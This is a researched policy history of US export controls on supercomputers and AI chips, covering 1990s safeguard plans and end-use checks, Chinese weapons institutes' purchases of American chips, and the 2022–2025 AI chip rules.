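A government could allow a sale and supervise the computer afterwards. This made most sense when the buyer had a real civilian use for a computer that was also fast enough for weapons work. An inspector can easily check whether a computer is still in the right building, but finding out what it has been calculating is much harder, because the same machine, and often the same program, can do both civilian and military work.

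### Serpukhov and India

In 1970 the British company International Computers Limited (ICL) was trying to sell two of its 1906A computers, worth more than £5 million, to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, near Moscow. The United States objected to the sale, even though the institute plainly had a civilian use for the machines. It had the most powerful particle accelerator in the world, and Western European physicists worked there with Soviet colleagues.

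Edward Heath, the British Prime Minister, discussed the sale with President Nixon that December. Hansard (1971), the official record of the British Parliament, shows that on 2 July 1971 he announced that Washington had withdrawn its objection and that the contract would include special conditions. Members of Parliament had been asking since March whether Nixon had told Britain to insist on inspecting the computers on site and limiting what they could do, but Hansard records that Heath would not give details. One member, Tam Dalyell, asked whether the defence minister had studied how to tell if the Soviet Union was using computer components for military work. According to Hansard, the minister replied only that the government considered security whenever it licensed such exports.

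The visiting physicists may have been as useful a safeguard as any formal condition. Goodman and colleagues later argued that people are less likely to run sensitive military programs on a computer that Russians share with foreigners. A visitor who shares a machine will notice if it is often unavailable or if strangers are using it. But visitors are not there every night, and they stop coming when the collaboration ends.

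American agencies also worked out safeguards for individual installations. The Department of Defense (1975) sent the Commerce Secretary a report on the safeguards for one IBM installation, eight months after officials agreed at a meeting that it should send one.

Less is publicly known about how the US government supervised India's weather-forecasting Cray. The conditions probably resembled those that American regulations set out a few years later. A forecasting centre is one of the easier places to supervise because it runs the same few programs at the same times every day, so a long run of an unfamiliar program would stand out. The centre's researchers are harder to supervise because they keep writing new programs, which somebody has to understand before approving.

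### What a safeguard plan required

By the early 1990s American regulations set standard conditions, called the Supercomputer Safeguards Plan, for computers rated at 195 MTOPS or more. Goodman and colleagues divided them into "hard" controls, which prevent misuse, and "soft" controls, which help to detect it. The hard controls barred people of certain nationalities from the computer, restricted passwords, specified which programs could run and banned any connection to networks or remote terminals. The soft controls required staff to keep secure usage logs and inspect them daily, watch for attempts to break in, and record how each program used the processor and moved data in and out.

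The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out a later standard version, for licensed sales to tier 3 countries, the group that included Russia, China and India. The buyer had to sign it and promise to:

- use the computer only for approved purposes, and never for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that could carry them;
- get written permission before moving the computer to another owner, upgrading it or combining it with other machines;
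- keep it in a secure building, with security monitoring day and night;
- inspect programs when necessary and remove any that broke the licence conditions;
- approve every user, change passwords at unpredictable intervals and keep two years of logs;
- bar nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria unless the US government agreed;
- accept inspections at short notice, in which American officials could examine the programs, logs and list of users.

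These terms left most of the daily supervision to the buyer. One of the buyer's own employees would normally be the first to examine a suspicious program, and was supposed to delete it and report the breach to the exporter. Most commercial customers only had to sign the certificate. According to GAO, the US government relied largely on exporters to make sure that buyers kept their promises.

Even logs that nobody has falsified show only who ran which program, for how long and with how much memory. Goodman and colleagues thought this gave a good general idea of how people were using a computer, but was not enough to identify the problem a program was solving. For example, an airflow program reads the shape of an object from a data file, and its log entry may look much the same for a lorry as for a missile. To tell which it was, an inspector has to open the file and understand its contents.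 An American official had raised the same difficulty about the Cray for Israeli universities.

The American weapons laboratories had a similar problem with their own computers. The Cox Committee complained in its chapter *High Performance Computers* that Chinese visitors could use these machines and that the laboratories had no effective system for auditing the programs they ran. The laboratories therefore could not be sure that no visitor was doing weapons work. They owned the computers and employed some of the world's leading experts on weapons codes, so they had the skill to check but did not. An embassy official visiting a computer centre abroad did not own the machine and lacked that expertise.

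### The cost to civilian users

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) estimates the burden at five minutes each for the usage log and the log of authorised users, and half an hour for a monthly report. These figures cover only the paperwork and leave out staffing. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and people need holidays.

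The restrictions on access probably burdened scientists more. Under the older plan, nobody could connect to the computer remotely, so a researcher in another city had to travel to it. A university had to turn away some of its own students because of their nationality. The later plan allowed remote use with permission, but the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its guidance that each remote site might need its own addendum to the plan, signed by somebody there. One signature for the whole company was enough if the users only ran fixed business software, so scientists who wrote their own programs faced more paperwork than banks did.

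### Checks in the 1990s

The January 1996 rules removed the separate section on supercomputers and let officials decide whether a licence needed safeguards. Computers that no longer required a licence had no safeguard plan. The main protection left after delivery was the end-use check, a visit or inquiry to establish where a computer was and what its owner used it for.

In practice, these checks established only where the computer was. GAO reported in 1998 that the officials who made the visits had no special training in computers, and experts at the weapons laboratories said it was easy to hide what a machine was doing. Specialists could find out by examining its internal records, but this was expensive and intrusive. Commerce officials said they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring.

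Checking a computer's location still has some value. An American official visiting the institute that was supposed to have bought the Sun computer diverted to Changsha would have found that the machine was not there. But visits were rare. Embassy staff checked 20 computers worldwide in three years, and special teams from Washington made 19 more visits in 1997. Tier 3 countries alone bought 220 fast computers in less than two of those years.

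China had refused such visits since the early 1980s on grounds of sovereignty. In November 1997 Congress required a check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to a tier 3 country, and in June 1998 China agreed to cooperate. The Cox Committee said that China's conditions made the agreement useless. China did not consider American requests binding. It insisted that one of its own ministries carry out any check, and American officials could attend only by invitation. It also decided whether and when a check took place, and would not allow one more than six months after the computer arrived. After that, a buyer could move the computer without risking a visit.

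The committee was probably too quick to treat the Chinese ministry's role as a sign of bad faith. The governments of Britain, France and Germany also did these checks themselves and sent Washington the results, rather than let American officials carry them out. Iain Baird, a Commerce Department official, described the agreement with China more favourably than the committee did, saying that the ministry made its checks in the presence of the American commercial attaché. But the arrangement depends on trusting the government that does the checking, and China's trade ministry had already given a false answer in the Changsha case.

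By 12 November 1998, officials had completed one check in China under the agreement, and another was pending. The agreement did not apply to computers exported before 26 June 1998, and Commerce said that most later sales did not meet its terms. It therefore did not cover the computers that American companies had sold to Chinese civilian buyers without a licence, which were most of the machines the committee was worried about. Commerce planned to ask exporters to obtain certificates from the Chinese government so that more sales would qualify, but the Chinese office responsible reportedly had five staff. In *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001), Fred Thompson, chairman of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, still described verification in China as "virtually nil", although there had been "some more" checks since the first.

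With so few checks after delivery, it mattered more to screen buyers before the sale. Exporters sent the government more than 3,700 notices of planned sales to tier 3 countries between February 1998 and September 2000. Officials required a licence application for 204 of them. They approved 39 with conditions and did not approve 165, mostly by returning the application without a decision. The Commerce and Defense departments thought the notices were not worth having because these numbers were so small. GAO replied that nobody could judge this without knowing how the blocked computers might have helped a weapons programme. The screening also had a gap, because officials with no information about a buyer assumed that it was legitimate, according to a Defense Department study that the Cox Committee summarised.

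In January 2001 President Clinton raised the licence limit to 85,000 MTOPS, and in March the level for notices rose to match it. After that, the government no longer reviewed sales below the limit in advance.

### Tags, black boxes and other remedies

The Cox Committee described several ways to improve supervision. One, from a 1996 study by the research organisation RAND, was to attach an electronic tag to exported equipment that would find its position by satellite and report it to the United States. This was an early version of the location checks now proposed for AI chips. A more elaborate tag could also report how the equipment was used, such as whether the owner of a machine tool had made parts resembling aircraft components. RAND warned that buyers would choose untagged machines unless every seller used tags, and that tagging should never be the only form of oversight.

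The committee also listed four technical safeguards that American developers were working on in 1994. One was an operating system that would run only approved programs. Another was a sealed recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that would keep a permanent record of activity. "Meltdown" software would disable the computer unless the manufacturer updated it at fixed intervals. Auditing software would search large volumes of logs for the few events that a human inspector should examine.

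The last of these seemed the most promising to the committee, since a large part of the problem was a lack of people to read the logs. But the developers had not shown that any of the four was cheap, sensitive enough and hard to defeat, and the experts doubted that exporters would adopt them widely. The later standard plan still relied on ordinary logs that the buyer kept. Some commercial products did use an idea similar to meltdown software. GAO heard in 2000 that several programs on open sale needed a new key from the vendor each year to run. This lets the vendor control its own program, but not one that a weapons laboratory has written for itself.

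Tagging with remote monitoring was also among the twelve ideas GAO had collected by December 2000. Government and industry experts objected that it needed the buyer's cooperation, that honest customers would dislike it, and that a buyer left alone with the device could tamper with it. They also said remote monitoring could not establish what a computer was being used for. The other eleven ideas were mostly about which computers to control, and few led to a change in the rules.

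| Idea | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Tag computers and monitor them remotely | Not fully assessed by March 2001 |
| Count processors | Considered by Commerce's advisers but not adopted |
| Measure electrical power per MTOPS | Rejected, because equally fast computers could score differently |
| Use a standard test program | Advisers suggested more study; the 2006 measure still used theoretical speed |
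| Tie the limit to sales figures | Not adopted |
| Tie the limit to the list of the 500 fastest computers | Not adopted |
| Rate each computer at its highest possible speed after upgrades | Not adopted, though the safeguard plan banned upgrades without permission |
| Raise the limit to the speed of clusters | The January 2001 limit of 85,000 MTOPS was above the best cluster GAO had described |
| Control software | Clinton proposed more reliance on this in 2001, but officials had not worked out how |
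| Control network equipment | The 2006 measure in effect exempted ordinary networks |
| Control computers by memory speed | Not adopted directly, but the 2006 measure gave vector processors three times the weight of others |
| Develop military countermeasures | The Defense Department considered a special review unnecessary |

### A few large machines or thousands of small ones

Supervising computers had been practical when there were few of them. In the early 1990s, according to Goodman and colleagues, Cray had installed just over 300 of its main supercomputers and Intel had shipped 300 to 400 parallel machines, and the makers knew where these machines were. But a dozen or more companies were also selling about 500,000 workstations a year, too many for anyone to track.

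The cost of supervision does not fall with the price of the computer. The 434 machines that American companies planned to sell to China in the first nine months of 1998 were worth $96.9 million, or about $223,000 each on average. If five Western supervisors at one site each earned $50,000 a year, they would cost $250,000 a year, more than the average machine. A year of the same supervision would have added less than 1% to the price of a $30 million Cray. At five supervisors per machine, all 434 would have required about 2,170 people. Using the buyer's own staff would have cost less, but they would have been supervising their own employer.

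Small computers also reached their users through dealers. GAO found that one company had reported a dealer as the final user of its computers, and another had listed the purpose of several machines as "resale". Officials did not know whom to visit in such cases.

The legal requirement to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS would soon have become impractical. According to a review described by the Bureau of Industry and Security, there would be tens of thousands of computers at that level within months, and single chips would exceed it by late 1999 or early 2000. In 2004 the Defense and Energy departments identified a class of specialised high-end machines that they thought the government could still control. Their review, summarised in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), led to the new measure of computing power. As of August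 2026, the Export Administration Regulations still required licence applicants to submit a safeguard plan, signed by the end user, for high-performance computers going to tier 3 countries.

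## What is known of Chinese weapons institutes using American chips since 2010?

In 2010 Tianhe-1A became the first Chinese computer to top the published list of the world's 500 fastest, and Tianhe-2 took first place in 2013. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, built both with American processors. In the 1990s, American officials had worried mainly about complete computers sold to China. Chips were harder to track, because they passed through more intermediaries and a buyer could build one machine from however many it obtained.

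Most public evidence about the institutes' use of American chips comes from Chinese procurement records and research papers. A tender shows only that an organisation sought a chip. A contract award is better evidence that it bought one, but it does not record delivery. A research paper can show that scientists used the chip, and for what. Showing that the chip improved a weapon would require different evidence, such as a designer's account of what a calculation changed, which few people outside a weapons programme ever see.

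### The Entity List

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To add one, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS publishes a summary of the grounds but not the underlying intelligence.

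The committee added Chinese supercomputing organisations in three groups.

| Date | Organisations added | Stated grounds | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | American parts in Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" | Decided case by case |
| June 2019 | Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, Higon and two Higon affiliates | Military customers (Sugon), army ownership (Jiangnan), ties to Sugon (the other three) | Normally refused |
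| April 2021 | Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics, a Shanghai chip design centre and the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | Buying American goods for activities that support China's military, its modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction | Normally refused |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) gives the most specific grounds, since it names both the Tianhe computers and their purpose, "nuclear explosive activities". But American regulations use that phrase for anything from research on a nuclear explosive to its maintenance, so the bureau was not necessarily claiming that China had designed new warheads on the machines. The committee also treated the four supercomputing organisations fairly leniently. It decided that officials should judge licence applications for them individually, but normally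 refuse those for the seven alleged supporters of a terrorist network in the same notice.

Some public evidence connects Tianhe-2 with weapons designers. Lin and Strumpf (2023), in *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, cite 2017 work by researchers at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, which researches warhead design calculations. The work describes the key role of Intel chips in Tianhe-2 and in the analysis of nuclear reactors. However, reactor analysis is a different task from warhead design, and the American government has not published its evidence that anyone used Tianhe-2 for weapons.

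NUDT kept buying American goods after 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) records that it did so under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four other addresses in the same district of Changsha. "Guofang keji" is Chinese for "defence technology", so the alias was easy to recognise, but a seller who searched the list only for the English name could have missed it. BIS added the alias and the addresses to the list, and by then officials would normally refuse a licence for NUDT too.

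The Jiangnan Institute, which belonged to a research institute of the army's General Staff, depended less on American processors for its best-known machine. According to CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019), a Chinese state media report, the Jiangnan Institute designed the main chips of Sunway TaihuLight, then the third-fastest computer in the world. Sugon's products were more mixed, and its subsidiary Higon had set up two companies with the American chipmaker AMD.

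The grounds for the 2021 additions are the vaguest. The "and/or" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) leaves unclear which of the seven, if any, had helped a nuclear programme. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputing vital for developing many, "perhaps almost all", modern weapons, and gave nuclear and hypersonic weapons as examples. In 1998 the same department had told GAO that computers were not a choke point for military production. The two positions are compatible if weapons designers now depend more on simulation, but the department did not explain the change.

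### Phytium and the aerodynamics centre

Phytium, one of the companies listed in 2021, designed processors for servers and personal computers. The day after the listing, a Washington Post article reprinted by the University of Colorado (2021) described how Phytium's chips had reached a military research centre, the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center in Sichuan. The centre says it has eighteen wind tunnels. Its director was a major general, though he appeared in civilian clothes on its website. The United States had put the centre on the Entity List in 1999 for contributing to missile proliferation.

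In May 2016 the centre unveiled a "petascale" supercomputer to help design hypersonic missiles and other aircraft. (The article gives its speed as a trillion calculations a second, but petascale means at least a thousand times that.) Scientists there published papers in 2018 and 2019 about calculations they ran on two series of Phytium chips. The papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons. The evidence that the centre simulated the heat and drag on such missiles comes from former American officials and Western analysts, many of whom the Post did not name.

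The Phytium chips were not American either. Phytium designed them in China with American software from Cadence and Synopsys, and sold them to Chinese customers. Two Taiwanese companies also worked on the chips: Alchip completed the designs and TSMC manufactured them. All this was legal before the listing. Phytium had signed an agreement with Alchip that the chips were not for military use, and had told Alchip that Phytium's customers were civilian. The United States was therefore trying to control the tools and factories used to make a Chinese chip, a longer supply chain than any it had followed in the 1990s.

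Iain Boyd, who directs a national security centre at the University of Colorado, said hypersonic designers have to compare hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, which would be too slow and expensive to do by physical testing alone. He thought the work "could take a decade" without supercomputers. China had already fielded a medium-range hypersonic glide vehicle. Boyd's estimate makes it likely that computing helped with weapons of this kind, but nobody has shown which calculations were used to design China's vehicle, or that they ran on Phytium chips.

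### The nuclear weapons laboratory

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) is a more direct case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Certain Entries* (2020) identifies it as the complex responsible for the research, development and testing of China's nuclear weapons. CAEP had been on the Entity List since June 1997, but the policy was to consider licence applications for it case by case until June 2020, when BIS changed this to a presumption of refusal. BIS also added ten organisations that CAEP owned, ran or had direct ties to, because they had been buying American goods.

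Lin and Strumpf reviewed CAEP's procurement documents and found that it had bought American chips at least a dozen times between 2020 and January 2023. It bought the chips from resellers in China, and many were for a laboratory that studied computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes the modelling of nuclear explosions. Small Chinese companies fulfilled most of the tenders. A tender from November 2020 was for computing systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips, including four V100s, which were high-end processors for analysing large amounts of data.

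None of the purchases included chips launched in the previous two years. Versions of the Intel and Nvidia models that CAEP bought were sold openly on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Thubron wrote in *Chinese nuclear-weapons institute uses Intel, Nvidia hardware despite US tech ban* that the institute had bought its chips from Taobao and similar marketplaces, but the Journal had reported only that they were available there.

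The reporters also found at least 34 CAEP research papers from the previous decade involving American chips. Experts thought at least seven of these could have applications in maintaining a nuclear stockpile. Six of the seven were about inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers make a small amount of fuel undergo the reaction that occurs on a large scale in a thermonuclear weapon. The seventh had applications in fluid dynamics and explosion mechanics.

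Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who read the papers, said that countries use such fusion experiments to refine the codes with which they maintain their stockpiles without nuclear tests. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who also read them, said that insight into nuclear weapons was a primary driver of this research. The experiments provide measurements for validating the codes, and a country that has stopped testing cannot easily get these measurements any other way.

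Still, several steps separate the chips from a warhead. The scientists used graphics processors and other chips to improve the fusion devices. A better device could give better measurements, which could improve a code and so give designers more confidence in an ageing weapon. The papers are evidence for the first step only. Laser fusion also has a civilian purpose as a possible source of energy.

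The research in at least one paper ran on modest hardware, an Intel Core i7 processor and an Nvidia GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, which someone might buy to play video games. Nvidia replied that no company could track every personal computer and that the chips in CAEP's research were general-purpose ones found in consumer products. That description fits the graphics card but not the V100s in the tender. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, agreed that the restrictions were "insanely difficult to enforce" on sales abroad.

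### Military tenders for AI chips

From October 2022, the United States restricted the most advanced AI chips for all buyers in China, not only those on the Entity List. Researchers then began searching Chinese procurement records for the restricted models. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, reviewed over 100,000 documents with the New York Times and found Entity List organisations among the buyers. Reuters reviewed hundreds of tenders and found that ten Chinese organisations, including a state-run aviation research centre, had obtained advanced Nvidia chips in servers after the rules tightened in late 2023 (The Straits Times, *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*). Buying the chips was legal in China, and Reuters could not tell whether the sellers had imported them before the rules tightened.

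The largest study of Chinese military demand for American chips is John Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026). Costello, a former White House cyber official, wrote it for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. He examined more than 3,800 procurement records of the Chinese military (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) and government from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of the records listed a specific model of AI chip, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 records and the A800, a version made to comply with the 2022 U.S. export rules, in 70. The H100 appeared in 58 and its export version, the H800, in 17.

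These are counts of records, each of which may cover one chip or hundreds. Not every record is a sign of evasion, since the A800 was legal to export to China for about a year and some of the A100 records are from before the 2022 rules. NUDT awarded the largest contract in the study, worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million), to a Chinese distributor for a cluster of 474 linked computers. WireScreen did not identify the cluster's processors in its announcement.

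Units that work on simulations of nuclear explosions were among the organisations seeking Nvidia chips, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). The article gives no details of those units' requests, but it links a cyber unit's request for four A100 servers to password cracking, because the unit specified that the servers had to run a well-known program for that purpose.

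The records document suppliers' agreements to deliver chips but not the deliveries, so Costello overstated the case when he told the newspaper that his data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Some of the chips probably did arrive, because the military made many requests over six years and would probably have stopped asking for Nvidia models if it never received any. But this inference applies to the military as a whole, not to the nuclear simulation units in particular.

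Suppliers did not complete some of the Jiangnan Institute's tenders, and the institute had to reissue them in another form. Costello found that the controls had raised costs and slowed purchases, and that the military took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements and using shell companies. Military units also asked for servers from approved Chinese brands with Nvidia chips inside. Others rented computing time, which left no shipment for customs officers to stop. The military's logistics force, for example, awarded a contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for time on a commercial company's chips.

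In July 2026, The Wire China examined the sellers in the same market by comparing Nvidia's published list of more than 120 partners in China with WireScreen's procurement database. At least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List, including five of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close military ties. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan ($250,000). Some tenders specified Nvidia chips or their equivalent, but the records did not show that every deal included them. Nvidia said that any company could join its partner network and that membership did not mean a company received Nvidia products.

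### Universities and the H200

In January 2026 the Trump administration began allowing exports of a faster Nvidia chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. The rule excluded military users, and organisations on the Entity List remained under their separate restrictions. Bloomberg then found at least seven Chinese universities with military or defence ties seeking H200s, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*. Bloomberg could not establish whether any had succeeded. More than 25 universities and laboratories with such ties were using or seeking older Nvidia chips, and several blacklisted ones said on their websites that they were already using them. Many requests were for a single server with eight chips. Bloomberg found no violation of export controls.

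Military buyers do not always want chips for narrowly military purposes. NDTV's *Explained* (2025), which carries an earlier Reuters review, mentions a tender in which the air force's medical university sought eight H200s for medical AI and monitoring biological threats.

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an made the first well-documented purchase by one of the seven universities. It does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. On 21 October 2026, it recorded buying two H200s from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The chips were for its management school, which is unlikely to design missiles, but Reuters could not trace them after the sale.

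A cheaper contract from the same university is more relevant to weapons design. Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a longer version of the Reuters report, describes an April order for computing services on at least 24 A100s to run structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. Another university agreed to pay roughly 10 yuan an hour for each H800. At that rate, the order's price of 375,000 yuan would rent 24 chips for about two months of continuous work, and A100s are probably cheaper.

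That is enough for a serious series of calculations, but the published record does not show what the university wanted to simulate, which could have been a missile or an airliner. The university's cybersecurity school had separately rented two servers with eight H200s each for seven months to adapt and train AI models.

### Do small quantities matter?

Nvidia has given two main replies to these studies. The first is that the quantities are trivial. One spokesperson told Bloomberg it was "silly" to think that China's armed forces depend on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip that Nvidia makes). Another, John Rizzo, told the New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more. The second reply is that China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military needs, with millions to spare.

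Michael Deng, a technology analyst at Bloomberg Economics, accepted that an eight-chip server was far too small to train the most advanced AI models. But he thought it was enough to adapt an existing Chinese model for cyber operations or developing autonomous weapons, and that the work would run significantly faster on H200s than on Chinese chips. Rizzo's figure of 100,000 is an even worse guide to what simulation requires, because one modern server is powerful compared with the machines on which American designers developed most of their warheads.

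The same history strengthens Nvidia's other reply, at least for weapons design. If a weapons laboratory can do useful work with a few dozen chips, China almost certainly makes enough for it. But Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official who has published research on the Chinese military's use of American technology, told Bloomberg that the military had no realistic alternative to Nvidia for now, because Nvidia's chips were better and there were too few Huawei designs in production. His second reason is plausible for China as a whole, where companies are competing for the same chips, but less convincing for a nuclear weapons laboratory, which a government short of computing power would normally supply first. Procurement records also show the military asking for Huawei chips.

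The continued requests for Nvidia models suggest that military buyers prefer them. The buyers may want the extra speed, or may already have programs written for those chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down this preference, and WireScreen has one in making its records look important. Neither has published a comparison of the same weapons calculation on American and Chinese chips, which would be the best way to measure how much the American chips help.

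### How far the evidence goes in each case

The table gives the furthest stage that public evidence supports for each case. "Bought" includes rentals and contract awards without proof of delivery.

| Case | Furthest stage | Work named in public |
|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 | Used | Reactor analysis (Tianhe-2); nuclear weapons work according to the US government |
| NUDT's purchases under another name | Bought, according to BIS | None |
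| Organisations listed in 2021 | Bought, according to BIS | Military support, unspecified |
| Phytium chips at the aerodynamics centre | Used, but the chips were Chinese | Aerodynamic calculations |
| CAEP's purchases from 2020 | Bought | Fluid dynamics and supercomputing |
| CAEP's research papers | Used | Laser fusion, explosion mechanics |
| Nuclear simulation units in WireScreen's records | Sought | Simulation of nuclear explosions |
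| NUDT's 474-computer cluster | Bought, processors unidentified | None |
| Logistics force's rental contract | Bought | None |
| Nvidia partners' contracts | Sought, in some tenders | Varied |
| Universities requesting H200s, in Bloomberg's review | Sought | Mostly unspecified |
| Universities with older Nvidia chips | Used, by their own account | Varied |
| Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200s | Bought | None; for the management school |
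| Northwestern Polytechnical's 24 rented A100s | Bought | Structural and airflow simulation |

Public evidence does not show that an American chip improved a weapon in any of these cases. The CAEP papers come closest, because scientists at a nuclear weapons laboratory used American chips in research that could help maintain warheads. Establishing that the chips improved a weapon would still require showing both that the results changed a decision about a warhead and that the laboratory could not have obtained them with other chips. The second would be hard to show for research done on a gaming card.

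## How did weapons design become a reason to control AI chips?

Until October 2022, American officials mostly tried to keep fast chips away from particular Chinese organisations, such as the National University of Defense Technology and the nuclear weapons laboratory. That month BIS began to restrict the most advanced AI chips for every buyer in China, and weapons design was one of its reasons. BIS has revised the rules several times since. In 2022 it emphasised computers that simulate nuclear explosions and missiles. By 2026 it was writing mainly about AI models, which might help a weapons programme in different ways.

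### The October 2022 rule

The original rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), stated that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers "to improve calculations in weapons design and testing", including for nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other advanced missiles. It also cited two dangers from AI: the surveillance of Chinese citizens, and China's use of these machines to speed up its commanders' decisions and improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and intercepting signals. BIS thus included both weapons simulation and military AI from the start, without ranking them.

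Officials published little new evidence about weapons simulation. They pointed instead to the Entity List decisions of 2015, 2019 and 2021, and to an American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The forecast is a good reason to worry about China's weapons programme in general, but building more warheads of a proven design depends more on factories and materials than on new calculations.

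The rule's main novelty was that it applied even if the seller knew of no link to weapons. Earlier controls on helping weapons programmes generally applied only to people who knew they were helping. BIS argued that military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian research and industry to defence, had made it harder for people to know when they were helping. It made this argument about Americans who help Chinese factories produce advanced chips, but the same reasoning applies to the chips themselves. Under the new rule, a seller needed a licence to sell any chip above a certain performance to anyone in China, and BIS would normally refuse. Officials no longer had to work out what a buyer would calculate, which they had failed to do in the 1990s.

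BIS also extended its restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List to cover more products made outside the United States with American technology. One of these organisations, Phytium, had relied on a Taiwanese factory.

### One test for supercomputers and another for chips

One of the rule's two tests applies to a complete machine. *Expanded Export Controls on Doing Business with China*, a legal summary, quotes BIS's definition of a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflop/s in double precision, or 200 petaflop/s in single precision (32-bit arithmetic), within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about 1,180 cubic metres, roughly a room 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling. A supplier needed a licence to provide certain controlled goods for such a machine in China.

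The other test applies to a single chip, regardless of its intended use. Under its 2022 rule, BIS multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of those operations. The chip needed a licence if the result was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

A machine can meet the supercomputer test without containing any controlled chips. A server processor that performs 5 teraflop/s in double precision scores 5 × 64 = 320 on the chip test, far below 4,800, yet 20,000 of these processors in one hall make a supercomputer of exactly 100 petaflop/s. Conversely, a hall full of controlled chips may not be a supercomputer under the definition. A chip that performs 300 teraflop/s at 16 bits and cannot handle longer numbers scores 4,800, but any number of these chips would have no capacity in single or double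 precision. Most AI chips can do some arithmetic at 32 or 64 bits, so a large enough cluster of them will meet both tests.

The supercomputer test is closer to the needs of weapons designers, whose codes usually run in double precision. But its limit is a thousand times the speed that the Energy Department had wanted to reach by 2004 for stockpile stewardship, so a weapons laboratory could do a great deal of useful work on a machine below that limit. A laboratory on the Entity List would still face separate restrictions. The chip test makes more sense as a control on AI, which needs huge numbers of low-precision operations and fast links between chips.

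### How the stated danger changed

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap in October 2023 by replacing the test of connection speed with measures of total processing performance (TPP) and performance relative to chip size. From 17 November 2023, companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo also needed licences for their operations elsewhere, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS later described the October 2023 rules as aimed at chips "critical for military advantage", a phrase that could cover weapons simulation but also almost any other military use of computers.

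A year later the aim was broader still. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the December 2024 rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. BIS regarded Chinese progress in both fields as a substantial risk to American security. Among other things, the rules added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

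In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country. For the first time, BIS also proposed to control the weights of some advanced AI models, the numbers a neural network learns in training. The aim, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce it.

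At the same time, BIS issued guidance about renting chips to Chinese companies. It warned that a supplier might need a licence to send advanced chips to a cloud company abroad if it knew both that the cloud company would use them to train an AI model for a customer based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the customer would use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Weapons were again central to the official reasoning, but BIS was now worried about what a trained model might contribute, rather than about a simulation code running on the chips.

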